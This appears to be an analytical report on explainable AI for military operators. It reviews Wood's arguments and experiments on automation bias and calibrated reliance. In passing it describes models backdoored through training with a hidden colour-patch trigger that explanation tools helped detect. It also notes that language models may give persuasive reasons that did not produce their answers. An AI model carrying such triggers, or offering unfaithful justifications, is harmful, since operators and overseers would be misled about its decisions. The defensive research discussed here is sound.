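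Chen and colleagues expected each addition to the screen to increase the operator's workload, and hoped to offset some of this by having the computer work out the projections. Their advice on uncertainty is more questionable. They recommend that military displays give the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people tend to take bigger risks when a choice is presented in terms of losses. But a 90% chance of success means the same as a 10% chance of failure, so whoever chooses the wording influences the decision. The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with a commander's need to know when the system fails. The 2014 report only proposed the model and called for experiments, which other researchers and the laboratory itself later carried out.

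### One route, explained twice

Suppose a planning program has to choose a route for a surveillance drone that will watch a bridge. The direct route follows a valley past a radar site, and the northern route goes round behind a ridge. The program calculates a cost for each route,

C = t + 200d + 100c

where t is the flight time in minutes, d is the chance that enemy radar detects the drone, and c is the chance that the drone loses contact with its operator. It recommends the route with the lower cost.

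| | Northern route | Valley route |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time, t | 41 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Chance of detection, d | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Chance of losing contact, c | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Cost, C | 41 + 10 + 20 = 71 | 32 + 40 + 5 = 77 |

An engineer might want this explanation:

> The system selected the northern route, which had a total penalty of 71 against 77 for the valley route. The northern total consists of 41 for time, 10 for detection and 20 for contact. The valley total consists of 32 for time, 40 for detection and 5 for contact. The detection estimates came from radar model 3.2, and the wind data were from 06:00. The search ended normally after 212 steps.

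The operator, who is about to launch at 11:00, needs something different:

> The program recommends the northern route. The drone will reach the bridge at 11:41, nine minutes later than through the valley, but radar would detect it on 1 flight in 20 instead of 1 in 5. The drone has a 1 in 5 chance of losing contact behind the ridge, in which case it would continue to the bridge. The wind report is five hours old. If headwinds on the ridge add more than six minutes to the flight, the program would recommend the valley instead.

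Both accounts are true and come from the same calculation. The engineer can use the first to find out whether one term is too large or the search stopped too early, but the operator would find it hard to use before launch. The second account expresses the six-point difference between the routes as six minutes of headwind, which the operator can check by asking for a newer weather report. It also covers all three of the Army's levels. An operator with only a few seconds could read the recommendation, the arrival time and the warnings, and skip the comparison with the valley.

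Neither account explains why the formula uses the numbers 200 and 100. Someone decided that certain detection is as bad as a 200-minute delay, and that certain loss of contact is half as bad. If they had given loss of contact a weight above 140, the program would have recommended the valley. A commander who must not lose contact with the drone needs to know about this choice before anyone uses the planner. The operator's explanation also doesn't justify the 1 in 5 chance of detection. If that figure came from a learned model of enemy radar, a clear explanation of the route would depend on a number that nobody can explain.

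### Explanations in layers

A planner could keep both accounts and give each person the appropriate one. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) instead proposes combining everything that different people need in a single explanation with three linked layers. The bottom layer ties the explanation to the model's internal states, so that it isn't purely made up afterwards. The paper calls this layer "traceability", although it is different from keeping records for a later investigation. The middle layer describes how the input relates to the output in terms that people understand, and the top layer refers to the policies and other knowledge that would give someone confidence in the system.

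Their example is a public market under video surveillance. Software detects sudden movements that look violent, and the system then retrieves sound recordings from the same place. The recordings contain rhythmic chanting, and the activity turns out to be a harmless local dance. The bottom layer would mark the movements and sounds that affected the result. The middle layer would give the system's reason for interpreting them as a dance, and the top layer would show that the system had considered both a harmless and an aggressive interpretation.

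Unlike two separate texts, a layered explanation lets a reader with doubts move from the short reason to the evidence for it. The Army Research Laboratory's news release *Army researchers enhance AI critical to Soldier-machine teamwork* (2020) describes this as going from high-level rationales to lower-level detail, and says that such systems must suit decision-makers without technical training. For the route planner, the links between layers would be easy to build because the calculation is simple. For a large neural network, the links can be no better than the available methods for finding out what affected the output, and a neat short reason could hide a weak link to the evidence.

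Preece and Cerutti also consider a case where the software can't recognise the dance because that takes local knowledge. The software then shows the movements and sound to an experienced person, who can supply that knowledge. This may be the more realistic use of an explanation, since the operator doesn't have to understand the whole model to notice that it can't recognise local dances.

### Wood's case for trained teams

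Requirements for predictability and explanations tend to appear together in official texts. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, quotes the Pentagon's requirement that autonomous weapons be "readily understandable to trained operators". A draft text from a UN expert group would require the weapons' effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use".

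In the 2024 article that defends predictability for guns like the Phalanx, Wood doubts that explanations deserve so much weight. Wood recommends including them for engineers who design a system or investigate its faults, but argues that the people who take the system into battle would benefit far more from long training with that particular machine, and that explanations might even make such training seem unnecessary. The argument has five premises, some much stronger than others.

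**Many weapons contain no opaque AI to explain.** Some missiles home in on the radio emissions of radar stations, and some anti-tank munitions find heavy vehicles by sound, ground vibration or radar. Most of these weapons use no AI. Wood adds that opaque AI, where it exists, is often harmless. The programs that beat human pilots in DARPA's simulated dogfights are almost certainly opaque, but a close-range fight between jets carries little risk of hitting the wrong target.

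This was a fair description of most autonomous weapons in 2024, but it is becoming less accurate. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, that reportedly learned to recognise targets from more than 800,000 image frames. That many frames would make a little over nine hours of film at cinema speed, and they question whether this is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. They also describe modules that let Ukrainian drones complete an attack after jamming has cut the link to the operator. The description was never true of the decision-support products that rely on image recognition or language models.

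Explanations are useless during a mission when the weapon is off the loop, because no one is overseeing it and able to read its reasons. Wood also doubts that explanations would help much before launch. A list of everything the weapon might meet, from every angle and in all weather, would be too long to use, and a shorter list might leave out the situation that arises.

The claim about the mission is plainly right, but the one about the time before launch is weaker, because a useful explanation doesn't have to be a list of situations. Wood's 2026 article gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so a responsible commander would keep it away from building sites, or use it over farmland only at night, when the farmers are at home. Someone who knows which signals the weapon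 responds to can work out the danger to bulldozers without ever having seen it attack one. That knowledge is a simple explanation of how the whole weapon works, and it is most useful before launch.

**An explanation can be too short to include what matters or so full that it overloads people.** Wood uses Rudin's nearly identical heatmaps for "husky" and "flute" to show that an explanation can look informative when it isn't. Soldiers who have seen a system perform well may come to treat its explanations as justifications and fail to notice a bad one. A fuller explanation would take too long to read in combat and might require an engineer's training as well as a soldier's. Mohan (2022), in *Managing Expectations*, reports a similar concern from evaluations of DARPA's projects, that the effort of interpreting explanations could reduce users' performance.

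Layered explanations are a partial answer, since one account no longer has to serve everyone. The route example suggests another. An operator needs only the factors that could change the decision and that the operator can check, such as the age of the wind report. But a designer has to choose those factors in advance. If the drone gets into trouble for a reason the designer never considered, such as a new kind of jammer, the short explanation will probably not mention it. Wood's dilemma therefore remains for unforeseen failures, which may be the most dangerous.

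**Explanations may encourage forces to move operators between systems.** If every system provides explanations, officers may assume that anyone with general training can operate any of them. Wood thinks this would be a mistake because a short explanation can't cover the subtle factors behind a system's behaviour. Explainability could also become a "check box" that lets a force deploy a system that nobody knows well.

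Wood is predicting how institutions will behave, and presents no case in which this has happened. The prediction is plausible because training people on one system at a time is expensive, but a force could tick a box for "predictable" or "trained" just as easily. Armed forces also have to replace experienced operators who go on leave, get promoted or are killed. An explanation would help the replacements, provided that nobody treats it as a substitute for training.

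**A trained team does better when it can predict its machine.** Wood compares an opaque AI system to a combat dog. No one can read a dog's reasons from its brain, and it sometimes acts unexpectedly, but a good handler usually knows when it will behave. An animal psychologist might know more than the handler about what drives dogs in general but still predict this dog less well. Wood would therefore like people to think of themselves as handlers of AI systems rather than users.

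Wood's own dog, Buddy, is another example. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing, including sniffing for a place to relieve himself, sniffing because there might be food, and sniffing because he knows there is food. The last kind is faster and more frantic, and means that the lead has to go on at once. A stranger couldn't use this explanation without knowing how Buddy normally sniffs, because "faster" and "more frantic" are relative to that.

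The example is persuasive about strangers, but it doesn't show that reasons are unimportant. Wood sorts Buddy's sniffing by its cause, and says that the cause determines what the owner has to do. Long familiarity with the dog lets Wood recognise those causes. An operator might hope to recognise a system's reasons from an explanation, although Wood is right that the operator would also need to know how the system normally behaves.

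The comparison has other weaknesses, and Wood acknowledges that dogs and AI systems differ in many ways. People have some natural insight into a hungry or frightened animal, but a recognition program can fail because of a pattern in the pixels that no person would notice. Unlike a dog, a program can also change overnight through a software update, which can make months of experience with it misleading. A handler usually has one dog, and Wood would allow a handler a small group of linked systems at most, but the planning project Chen and colleagues describe was meant to let one operator supervise several different kinds of unmanned vehicle.

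Wood cites the 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655 as historical evidence. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the advanced Aegis combat system, mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood attributes this to overconfidence in the system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, and argues that explainable software would not have addressed the real problem. The case supports better training and teamwork. But an interface is poor partly because it doesn't show people what they need to know, and the Army's transparency model is meant to correct that.

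### Whether prediction is enough in new conditions

Wood accepts that AI systems will sometimes surprise their handlers, because no training can include everything. Wood discusses an example from Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a UN research institute's report on the subject. A drone is sent to map a network of tunnels, and nobody can predict exactly what it will do because nobody knows what is inside. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels. What matters is whether people can predict what the drone will do if it meets, say, a locked door or a flooded passage.

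That is the right test, but an operator may not be able to pass it through experience alone. The program that flags trucks as missile launchers recommends firing only when convoy movement and a certain radio signal are both present. Suppose that on the road where the operator has worked for six months, every truck with that radio has travelled in a convoy, and no other truck has. The operator would have predicted every recommendation correctly whether they believed the program responds to the radio, the convoy or the combination.

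The unit then moves to a region where launchers travel alone. An operator who believed that the radio was enough would expect the program to recommend firing at a lone launcher with its radio on, but the program doesn't, because only one of the two cues is present. The operator could not have learned this from six months of perfect predictions. An explanation such as "The program would not have recommended firing if the truck had been travelling alone" would have warned the operator.

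A good training programme could also have revealed the program's reliance on convoys by sending a truck out alone with its radio on. Wood assumes that responsible developers will test their systems under many conditions, and such testing would often find the problem. But someone has to think of separating the two cues, and an explanation gives them a reason to do so. The operator or commander still has to judge whether relying on convoys is sensible in the new region, because the explanation doesn't show that.

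Explanations and predictability are therefore less opposed than Wood suggests. Gunning's briefing treats a user's ability to predict the system as one measure of a good explanation. How people should learn to predict a machine is still in dispute, as is how much of their limited training time they should spend on its reasons rather than on practice. Wood offers an analogy in favour of practice but no experiment that compares the two.

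### From weapons to recommendations

The 2024 article is mainly about autonomous weapons, and its conclusion is harder to defend for decision-support systems. A commander decides where and when to rely on an autonomous weapon before launching it, but an analyst using decision-support software has to judge its recommendations one at a time.

Being able to predict the software's choices is less helpful for this task. If analysts could foresee which items it would pick out of thousands of hours of video, they would hardly need it. They can learn from experience how often it is right, and perhaps that it does worse at dusk or in rain. But a good overall record doesn't show which recommendations are wrong. To find those, analysts need information about each recommendation, such as an explanation or independent evidence about the target.

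Wood and colleagues describe Lavender, an Israeli database known mainly from journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts. It gives people a risk score based on things like their phone contacts, social media connections and frequent changes of residence. In a war, civilians also move often because they are fleeing. If officers can see that a high score depends mostly on recent moves, they have a reason to check whether the person is a refugee, which they would not have if they knew only that the scores are usually right.

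Wood's later article, from 2026, supports treating the two kinds of system differently. It distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand over their will. A soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a certain grid square, and sends a suitable weapon to do it, has made the decision and remains responsible for it. With decision support, the person responds to the machine's recommendation. Wood fears that people will come to trust the machine's judgment above their own and stop making real choices, even though they formally approve every strike. Wood doesn't think this is true of all decision-support systems, since much depends on their design and on how people train with them.

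If that is right, the earlier argument can't be applied unchanged to decision support. It relied on a person having done the thinking before launch, and decision support may weaken that habit. *Stop Saying "AI"* warns that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another, and the same must be true of arguments defending a system.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that decision-support systems formally preserve human authority over the use of force, but that lack of time, limited human attention and the system's opacity can together reduce people to a marginal role in the decision. On this view, a readable explanation would remove the opacity, but reading it would take up some of the little time available.

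Operators may not defer as readily as Wood fears. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that found reluctance to follow a targeting system rather than excessive trust in it. Explanations reduced that reluctance, which is an improvement only if the recommendations people became more willing to follow were correct. Wood's concern about the order of events also applies to a system that explains itself. The operator in the route example would read good reasons for flying north before thinking about the valley.

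## What experiments show about operators who are given explanations

An explanation can help an operator notice that a recommendation is wrong, but it can also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. To find out which happens, researchers give people a machine that is sometimes wrong, show explanations to some of them, and count how often they follow its recommendations. Explanations help if people follow the machine more when it is right and override it more when it is wrong, which researchers call calibrated reliance. If people instead tend to accept the machine's output without enough checking, they show automation bias.

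### Why more trust is not enough

Suppose a program recommends one of two routes for a convoy to an operator 100 times, and 70 of the recommendations are right. Whenever the operator rejects a wrong recommendation, the convoy takes the right route. The invented numbers below compare three versions of the program's display.

| Display | Right recommendations accepted (of 70) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 30) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
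|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 12 | 62 | 50 + 18 = 68 |
| Persuasive explanation | 64 | 28 | 92 | 64 + 2 = 66 |
| Useful explanation | 60 | 6 | 66 | 60 + 24 = 84 |

With the persuasive explanation, the operator accepts 92 recommendations instead of 62 and would probably report much more trust in the program. But the operator makes two fewer correct decisions, because the explanation is persuasive whether or not the program is right. The useful explanation changes which recommendations the operator accepts but barely changes how many. Researchers who measured only trust would wrongly choose the persuasive explanation over the useful one.

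The number of correct decisions can also mislead, because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. An operator who accepts a wrong recommendation to strike may kill civilians, while one who rejects a right recommendation may let a launcher escape. A good study therefore reports the number of each kind of error.

### Choosing between two plans

The most encouraging early result comes from Mercado and colleagues, in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants played an operator who sends several kinds of unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. In three out of eight missions, Plan A was the wrong choice because of outside information such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

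Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The basic display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and capabilities of the vehicles, in a text box and a wheel-shaped diagram. The third also showed the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

The first two columns below come from rates in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department. The last column combines the two in a ratio of five right recommendations to three wrong ones.

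| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Including reasons in the display helped participants accept right plans and reject wrong ones more often. Adding uncertainty information helped them reject more of the wrong plans but made little difference to how often they accepted right ones. Participants did not take longer to decide or report a heavier workload. Both their performance and their trust in the agent's decisions were higher with the fullest display than with the basic one.

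The reasons probably helped because, when the agent was wrong, the participants had information that it lacked. Someone who has just read a new instruction from the commander, and sees that the agent's reasons cover only speed and sensor coverage, has a good clue that the agent did not take the instruction into account. Reasons would be less useful if the agent had mistaken a fishing boat for a patrol boat, because the participant might have nothing to compare them with. The information on the displays was also always accurate, which an operator can't assume about a real system.

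The same figures can be used to ask when it is worth having a person check the machine at all. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, a the rate at which people accept right ones and r the rate at which they reject wrong ones, then

share of correct decisions = p·a + (1 − p)·r

Someone who accepts everything is correct in a share p of cases. Checking improves on this only if people catch more errors than they create by rejecting good advice, that is, if (1 − p)·r is greater than p·(1 − a). Rearranged, the condition is

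p < r / (r + 1 − a)

For the basic display, the limit is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.24), or about 70%. If the agent were right more often than that, people who kept to these rates would make fewer correct decisions than people who accepted every recommendation. With reasons the limit rises to 84%, and with uncertainty to 88%. These limits are only a rough guide, because people would probably become more accepting as a machine improved. They also give every error equal weight, whereas a force may be willing to lose several good recommendations to stop one strike on a school. Still, a worthwhile human check can become harmful as the machine improves, and explanations can keep the check worthwhile at higher levels of machine accuracy.

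### When one more detail undid the benefit

The US Army's experiments with a program called RoboLeader had less clear-cut results. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments, each with 60 people recruited through the University of Central Florida, with an average age of 21. Each participant supervised a convoy of one crewed vehicle, one ground robot and one drone in a simulated city. They also had to spot threats in the vehicles' camera feeds and answer questions from a commander.

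RoboLeader recommended a detour six times on each of three routes, and 12 of its 18 recommendations were right. Participants could catch the six errors by reading the commander's messages, which might report, for instance, that a hazard on the map had cleared.

In the first experiment, 20 people saw only the recommendation. Another 20 also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The last 20 saw the reason and how many hours old the fog report was.

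| Display | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | Trust score (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| Reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| Reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

People given no reason accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations, a fairly pure case of automation bias. People given a reason of a few words accepted about two thirds fewer wrong recommendations and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. Six of the eight participants who accepted all six wrong detours were in the group without reasons.

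Most of the gain then disappeared when participants were also shown the age of the report. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because participants couldn't tell from the age how confident to be in the report and so deferred to the program. In places they also suggest that participants had too much information, but this is less convincing, because the age was a single number and the group that saw it did not report a higher workload.

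Operators may still benefit from seeing how old information is. Mercado's participants rejected more wrong plans when they learned what the agent was unsure of. The two experiments differ in many ways, but it seems important that an operator who reads "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" knows which part of the plan to doubt, while one who reads "4 hours" has to work out whether four hours is too long. In the earlier surveillance drone example, the operator learned that the wind report was five hours old and also how much headwind would change the recommended route. Knowing how much headwind would matter may make the report's age useful.

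The group that made the best decisions reported the lowest trust and rated the program least usable. Its trust score was significantly lower than that of the group that saw the report's age, but not significantly lower than that of the group given no reasons. A developer who chose a display based on users' preferences would have rejected the one that led to the best decisions.

In Wright and colleagues' second experiment, the map showed hazards on the detour as well as on the original route, and the two groups given reasons also saw how RoboLeader had weighed each hazard. The reasons no longer made a significant difference to how many wrong recommendations people accepted. The average was 1.00 without reasons, 0.90 with reasons, and 1.50 with reasons and the age of each report.

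Wright and colleagues conclude that more information about the surroundings can offset some of the harm from a badly chosen explanation. People without reasons did accept far fewer wrong recommendations than in the first experiment. But on average they also rejected 3.75 of the 12 right ones, up from 0.85, and their score fell from 14.1 correct decisions out of 18 to 13.2. They seem to have become more sceptical of everything rather than better at telling good advice from bad. The comparison is loose, because the hazards on the two routes sometimes pointed in different directions, which made the choice harder. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest benefit from the reasons.

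Bhaskara's review covers these two lines of work and three similar studies from 2015 and 2016. Giving operators reasons usually improved performance, but adding further information often did not. In a study where people planned routes for a team of soldiers and a robot, those who saw the predicted consequences of each route used more fuel than those who saw only reasons. In another, predictions helped people understand what a robotic squad member was doing as it dealt with obstacles, but not when the display also showed uncertainty.

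Another study in the review found the same conflict between liking and performance. Participants accepted correct recommendations most often with a display that included uncertainty, but they rated that display the least usable. The researchers did not publish the statistics, so the difference may be due to chance. Bhaskara also notes that nobody had tested whether time pressure would cancel the benefits, or whether explanations gave people a more accurate picture of how the machine worked.

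### DARPA's programme

The idea for DARPA's explainable AI programme dates to 2015, and the research ran for four years from 2017, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*. The programme's two test areas represented two kinds of machine learning, according to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. In intelligence analysis, a model learns to classify things, and in autonomous systems, it learns to act through rewards.

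The programme tested its explanations on people to an unusual extent. A 2025 review found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI do so at all. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides from July 2021, Turek reports 12,700 participants. About 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 or so.

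According to Turek, users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but they performed better with explanations only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Measurements could also change over time, which is a reason to be careful with short experiments.

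The lesson about wrong answers matters most for calibrated reliance, because an explanation is most useful to an operator when the machine has made a mistake. However, the slides don't include the size of the effect or how often people caught the errors. Their findings on preference are more definite, but the Army's results are a good reason not to confuse preference with performance.

An explanation can teach users how a program behaves and still leave much of their problem unsolved. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on a program that looks for a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury, in medical images. To explain each diagnosis, their software picked out earlier images that would best teach a doctor how the program decides. Radiologists who used it could predict the program's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. Knowing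 how the program behaves would help them judge when to rely on it, but a medic treating a patient also needs to know whether the patient has the condition.

Some of the programme's clearest successes were for engineers. An attacker can tamper with a model's training so that a hidden trigger, such as a patch of a certain colour, makes it give a wrong answer. As of September 2020, a person using one of the programme's explanation tools detected such models better than automated systems alone. This supports Wood's view that explanations are valuable to the people who build and inspect systems, but it doesn't show whether an operator could use the same tool during a mission.

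The team at Oregon State University compared two types of explanation for a program that played a strategy game. One was a heatmap of the parts of the game that influenced the program, and the other was a set of bars showing the rewards it expected from each possible move. After a two-hour session, participants described how the program worked. Only those who had seen both types gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither.

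The results were different when participants had to predict the program's next move. The bars helped more than the heatmap, but people in every group were very inconsistent. An explanation can therefore improve what people say about a machine without making them reliably better at predicting what it will do. Someone training operators by Wood's standard would care more about prediction. The team concluded that no single explanation suited everyone, and Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who also worked in the programme, similarly found that explanations have to be closely tailored to the situation.

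The Oregon State researchers also adapted the Army's after-action review to AI. In an ordinary review, a unit discusses what it meant to do, what happened and why. In the AI version, people use the same structure to go through an agent's decisions and look for faults. This suits explanations that take time to understand, because nobody is waiting for a decision. Reviewers are deciding what to let the agent do next time, whereas operators in the RoboLeader experiments had to decide whether to accept an agent's current advice.

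### Professionals who misjudged their own reliance

Most of these studies used students or online volunteers. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, reports experiments that included experienced professionals and a task close to an intelligence analyst's work. Participants counted four-door sedans in blurry satellite images with help from what they believed was an AI agent.

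Some participants saw only the agent's count. The others saw a table of results from six statistical models, each with its own count (7, 4, 26, 8, 6 and 24 in the practice example). The table also contained measures of how well each model fitted its data, and participants learned to choose the model with the lowest values. Hood called this version highly explainable.

The professionals counted more accurately with the table. They also said they relied more on the agent's advice, but their answers were no closer to its recommendations. Surveys of operators may therefore be wrong about reliance as well as about which displays work best.

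The improvement is hard to credit to an explanation, because there was no agent to explain. Hood had made up the output, drawing each recommendation at random from a range centred on the correct count. Even if the six models had been real, the table would have shown which one fitted best but not why it counted a particular hatchback as a sedan. People also didn't follow the advice more closely, so they must have improved in some other way. Perhaps the intimidating table made them look at the picture for longer.

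If so, some of the benefit that other studies attribute to explanations may arise because any added material makes people concentrate more. Researchers could check by giving one group a sham explanation that matches the real one in length and style but has no useful content. Even a military customer who cares only that analysts counted better has a reason to find out why, because an empty table that makes people concentrate on the first day may stop working once they are used to it.

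Hood also let some participants choose which version to see. They were more accurate whichever version they chose, and disliked the agent less. Hood suggests that having a choice may matter more than a fuller explanation. Armed forces could try this cheaply, although crew members who set up their screens differently may find it harder to take over from one another.

In another set of experiments, Hood found that small changes in presentation can affect how much people rely on advice. Members of the public decided which films a studio should make, with advice from an agent that came either in words, such as "likely", or as a probability, such as 75%. Hood had led some participants to feel like experts and others to feel inexpert. Those who felt inexpert accepted more of the advice when it came in a different form from the one they had practised with. Choosing films is very different from choosing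 targets, but a software update could change a display in the same way, and the change may affect new operators most.

### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how far people would defer to a machine when lives seemed to be at stake. Participants in a simulated drone task had to tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty and decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people often reversed their judgments, including correct ones.

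In the first of the two experiments, it made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. In the second, people trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one. Holbrook and colleagues did not compare advice given with reasons to advice given without them. The robot also disagreed at random, so it had no real reasons for a faithful explanation to describe. The study is strong evidence that people can defer to worthless advice, but it can't show whether explanations would make them defer more or less.

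A follow-up experiment could have the same robot give a fluent but invented reason each time it disagreed. Any rise in reversals would then measure how persuasive explanations are when they contain no useful information. This would be a good test for language models, which can write a plausible reason for almost any answer.

Like the experiment with Israeli military personnel mentioned earlier, other recent work has found distrust. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from November 2025, compared robot and human advisers on ethical decisions in a military setting. People who received the robot's advice often questioned its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

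These comments don't necessarily contradict Holbrook's results. People may defer to a machine about what an image contains but reject its advice about what is right, which would be sensible if the machine had good sensors. What people write about their reliance may also differ from what they do, as Hood's professionals showed. A participant who adopts the robot's choice and then writes a personal justification for it would seem to have decided independently. To detect this, researchers need to know what the person would have chosen without the advice. Holbrook and colleagues recorded this by asking for a judgment first.

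Asking operators for their own judgment first might also address Wood's concern about those who read a machine's reasons before forming a view. But Holbrook's participants still deferred to the machine after committing to a judgment of their own.

### How far students can stand in for trained crews

The RoboLeader participants had about an hour and a half of training and had to score 90% on a test before they could begin. They understood the task, but they had never seen the program fail on a real road. Across the two experiments, five people fell asleep and had to leave. Crews are unlikely to fall asleep in combat, but they might six hours into a quiet surveillance shift.

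It is unclear whether trained crews would show more or less automation bias than students. Wright and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more likely to trust a machine too much when they were inexperienced, had a heavy workload or found the machine consistently reliable, so experience should protect a crew. But RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, and a force would not knowingly keep a route planner with that error rate. Operators of a better system would see errors less often and might stop looking for them. After 200 correct recommendations, they could leave unread an explanation that students would read carefully because they had just caught the program in a mistake.

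The experiments also put users under less time pressure than combat would. RoboLeader's users had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, but the simulation then paused until they decided. They were not slow, typically taking about eight seconds in the first experiment and eleven or twelve in the second, but they knew the convoy wouldn't drive into an ambush while they were reading. The finding that explanations do not slow people down comes mostly from conditions like these.

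The software in the Army's studies is also outdated. Researchers wrote RoboLeader's messages in advance. When the program was wrong, the reason it gave could be a hazard that had since cleared, and participants could learn this from the commander. A language model in a current planning assistant composes a new explanation each time, can answer follow-up questions, and may give reasons that aren't what produced its answer. The Army's studies didn't test that last kind of error. Mayne and colleagues did, but they used language models as the observers.

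The exact percentages depend on the task, the error rate and the people, so it would be a mistake to apply them to a targeting cell. Two broader findings seem more likely to carry over. The gap between what people like and what helps them appeared among students using RoboLeader and, in another form, among Hood's professionals. The finding that a few relevant words can do more good than a fuller account fits both the Army's results and DARPA's warning about the effort of interpreting explanations.

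None of these experiments tests Wood's main claim, that long training with one machine helps a crew more than explanations do. To test it, researchers could give some crews explanations and others an equal amount of extra practice time, then test both groups in conditions new to them. They would have to count how often crews accepted wrong recommendations and rejected right ones over weeks, using a machine that was wrong as rarely as a real one.

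## How explainable AI differs from ethical AI

According to C4ISRNET, Kenney distinguished ethical AI from explainable AI by who has to answer for a decision. Ethics work meant questioning the engineer about the code, and explainability meant questioning the algorithm about its decision.

An engineer's explanation of a program's design is no substitute for an explanation of its decisions. The engineer behind a program that flags trucks as missile launchers can say why they chose the training images and what error rate they accepted. This doesn't explain to the operator why the program flagged a particular truck, because the engineer never wrote a rule for that truck. With older software, the two explanations overlapped more. An engineer who had written a rule about tracks and gun turrets could point to it to explain both the design and the decision.

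Ethical AI involves more than an engineer's reasons for design choices. Those reasons may all be excellent, and a commander may still use the program on a road that only aid convoys travel. Ethics also covers whether to build the system at all, where and against whom people use it, and what happens to those nearby, and most of these questions aren't for the engineer to answer.

Explainability is only one part of the ethics of military AI. Australian defence researchers have a method for examining those ethics, which Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, applied to a planned system for commanding uncrewed vehicles. The method covers who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they record its actions. It divides these questions into 20 topics, including explainability, operators' education, the supply chain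 and the symbols that mark people and places as protected. The topics came from a single workshop, so the exact number means little, but any reasonable list would include many topics besides explainability.

Kenney's comparison with a Navy SEAL team also leaves out accountability. A team that explains its decisions after a deployment is accountable for them, and its superiors can retrain, promote or punish its members. A program may accurately report that it reacted to a radio signal, but that explanation doesn't make anyone accountable for the strike.

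### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation of a decision gives its causes, whereas a justification gives grounds for thinking the decision was right, or at least permissible. The two are easy to confuse because people use "reason" for both. For example, "the reason it flagged the truck was the radio signal" explains what a program did, while "there was good reason to attack the truck" is a justification, and whether it is correct depends on the truck, the people near it and the law.

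The law of armed conflict sets tests that a justification has to meet. Attackers must aim at fighters or military objects, take feasible precautions, and not attack if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the program flagged a truck because of its radio signal and its movement in a convoy, those reasons are some evidence that the truck is a military object. They don't account for the bus stop beside the road, or show whether the passengers there would have left if the attacker had waited ten minutes.

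A justification for an attack can also rest on facts that had no influence on the program. Suppose the program flagged a truck because of mud on the camera lens, and a patrol then saw launch tubes on the truck and nobody else on the road. The commander could justify attacking the truck, even though the program's reason for flagging it was worthless. The explanation would still matter, because the program could make the same mistake with another truck when no patrol is nearby to check.

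Allied IMPACT, the research system that Gaetjens and colleagues used as their model, handles explanation and ethics separately. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States developed it, and in a 2018 exercise it let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. One module explains the system's recommendations and shows where the information came from when the operator asks. Another takes the operator through nine required steps, drawn from the laws of armed conflict, before the operator can release a weapon. An operator could read a clear explanation in the first module and still have to stop at one of the nine steps in the second.

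Language models make people more likely to confuse a justification with an explanation. If a commander asks a planning assistant why it ranked a bridge first among possible targets, it may list the advantages of destroying the bridge. This justification may be a good one, and staff can check it against a map, but it may not be what produced the ranking.

### Four combinations

An explainable system can be used ethically or unethically, and so can an opaque one, as these invented examples show.

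| | Use meets moral and legal standards | Use violates them |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable | A program blocks artillery fire within 500 metres of any listed hospital and displays the rule and the distance | A program ranks houses for attack and truthfully shows that one came first because an enemy soldier's parents live there |
| Opaque | A neural network marks possible mines in sonar images, and sailors check each one with a camera before destroying it | A neural network flags travellers at a checkpoint, and soldiers detain them for months without any review |

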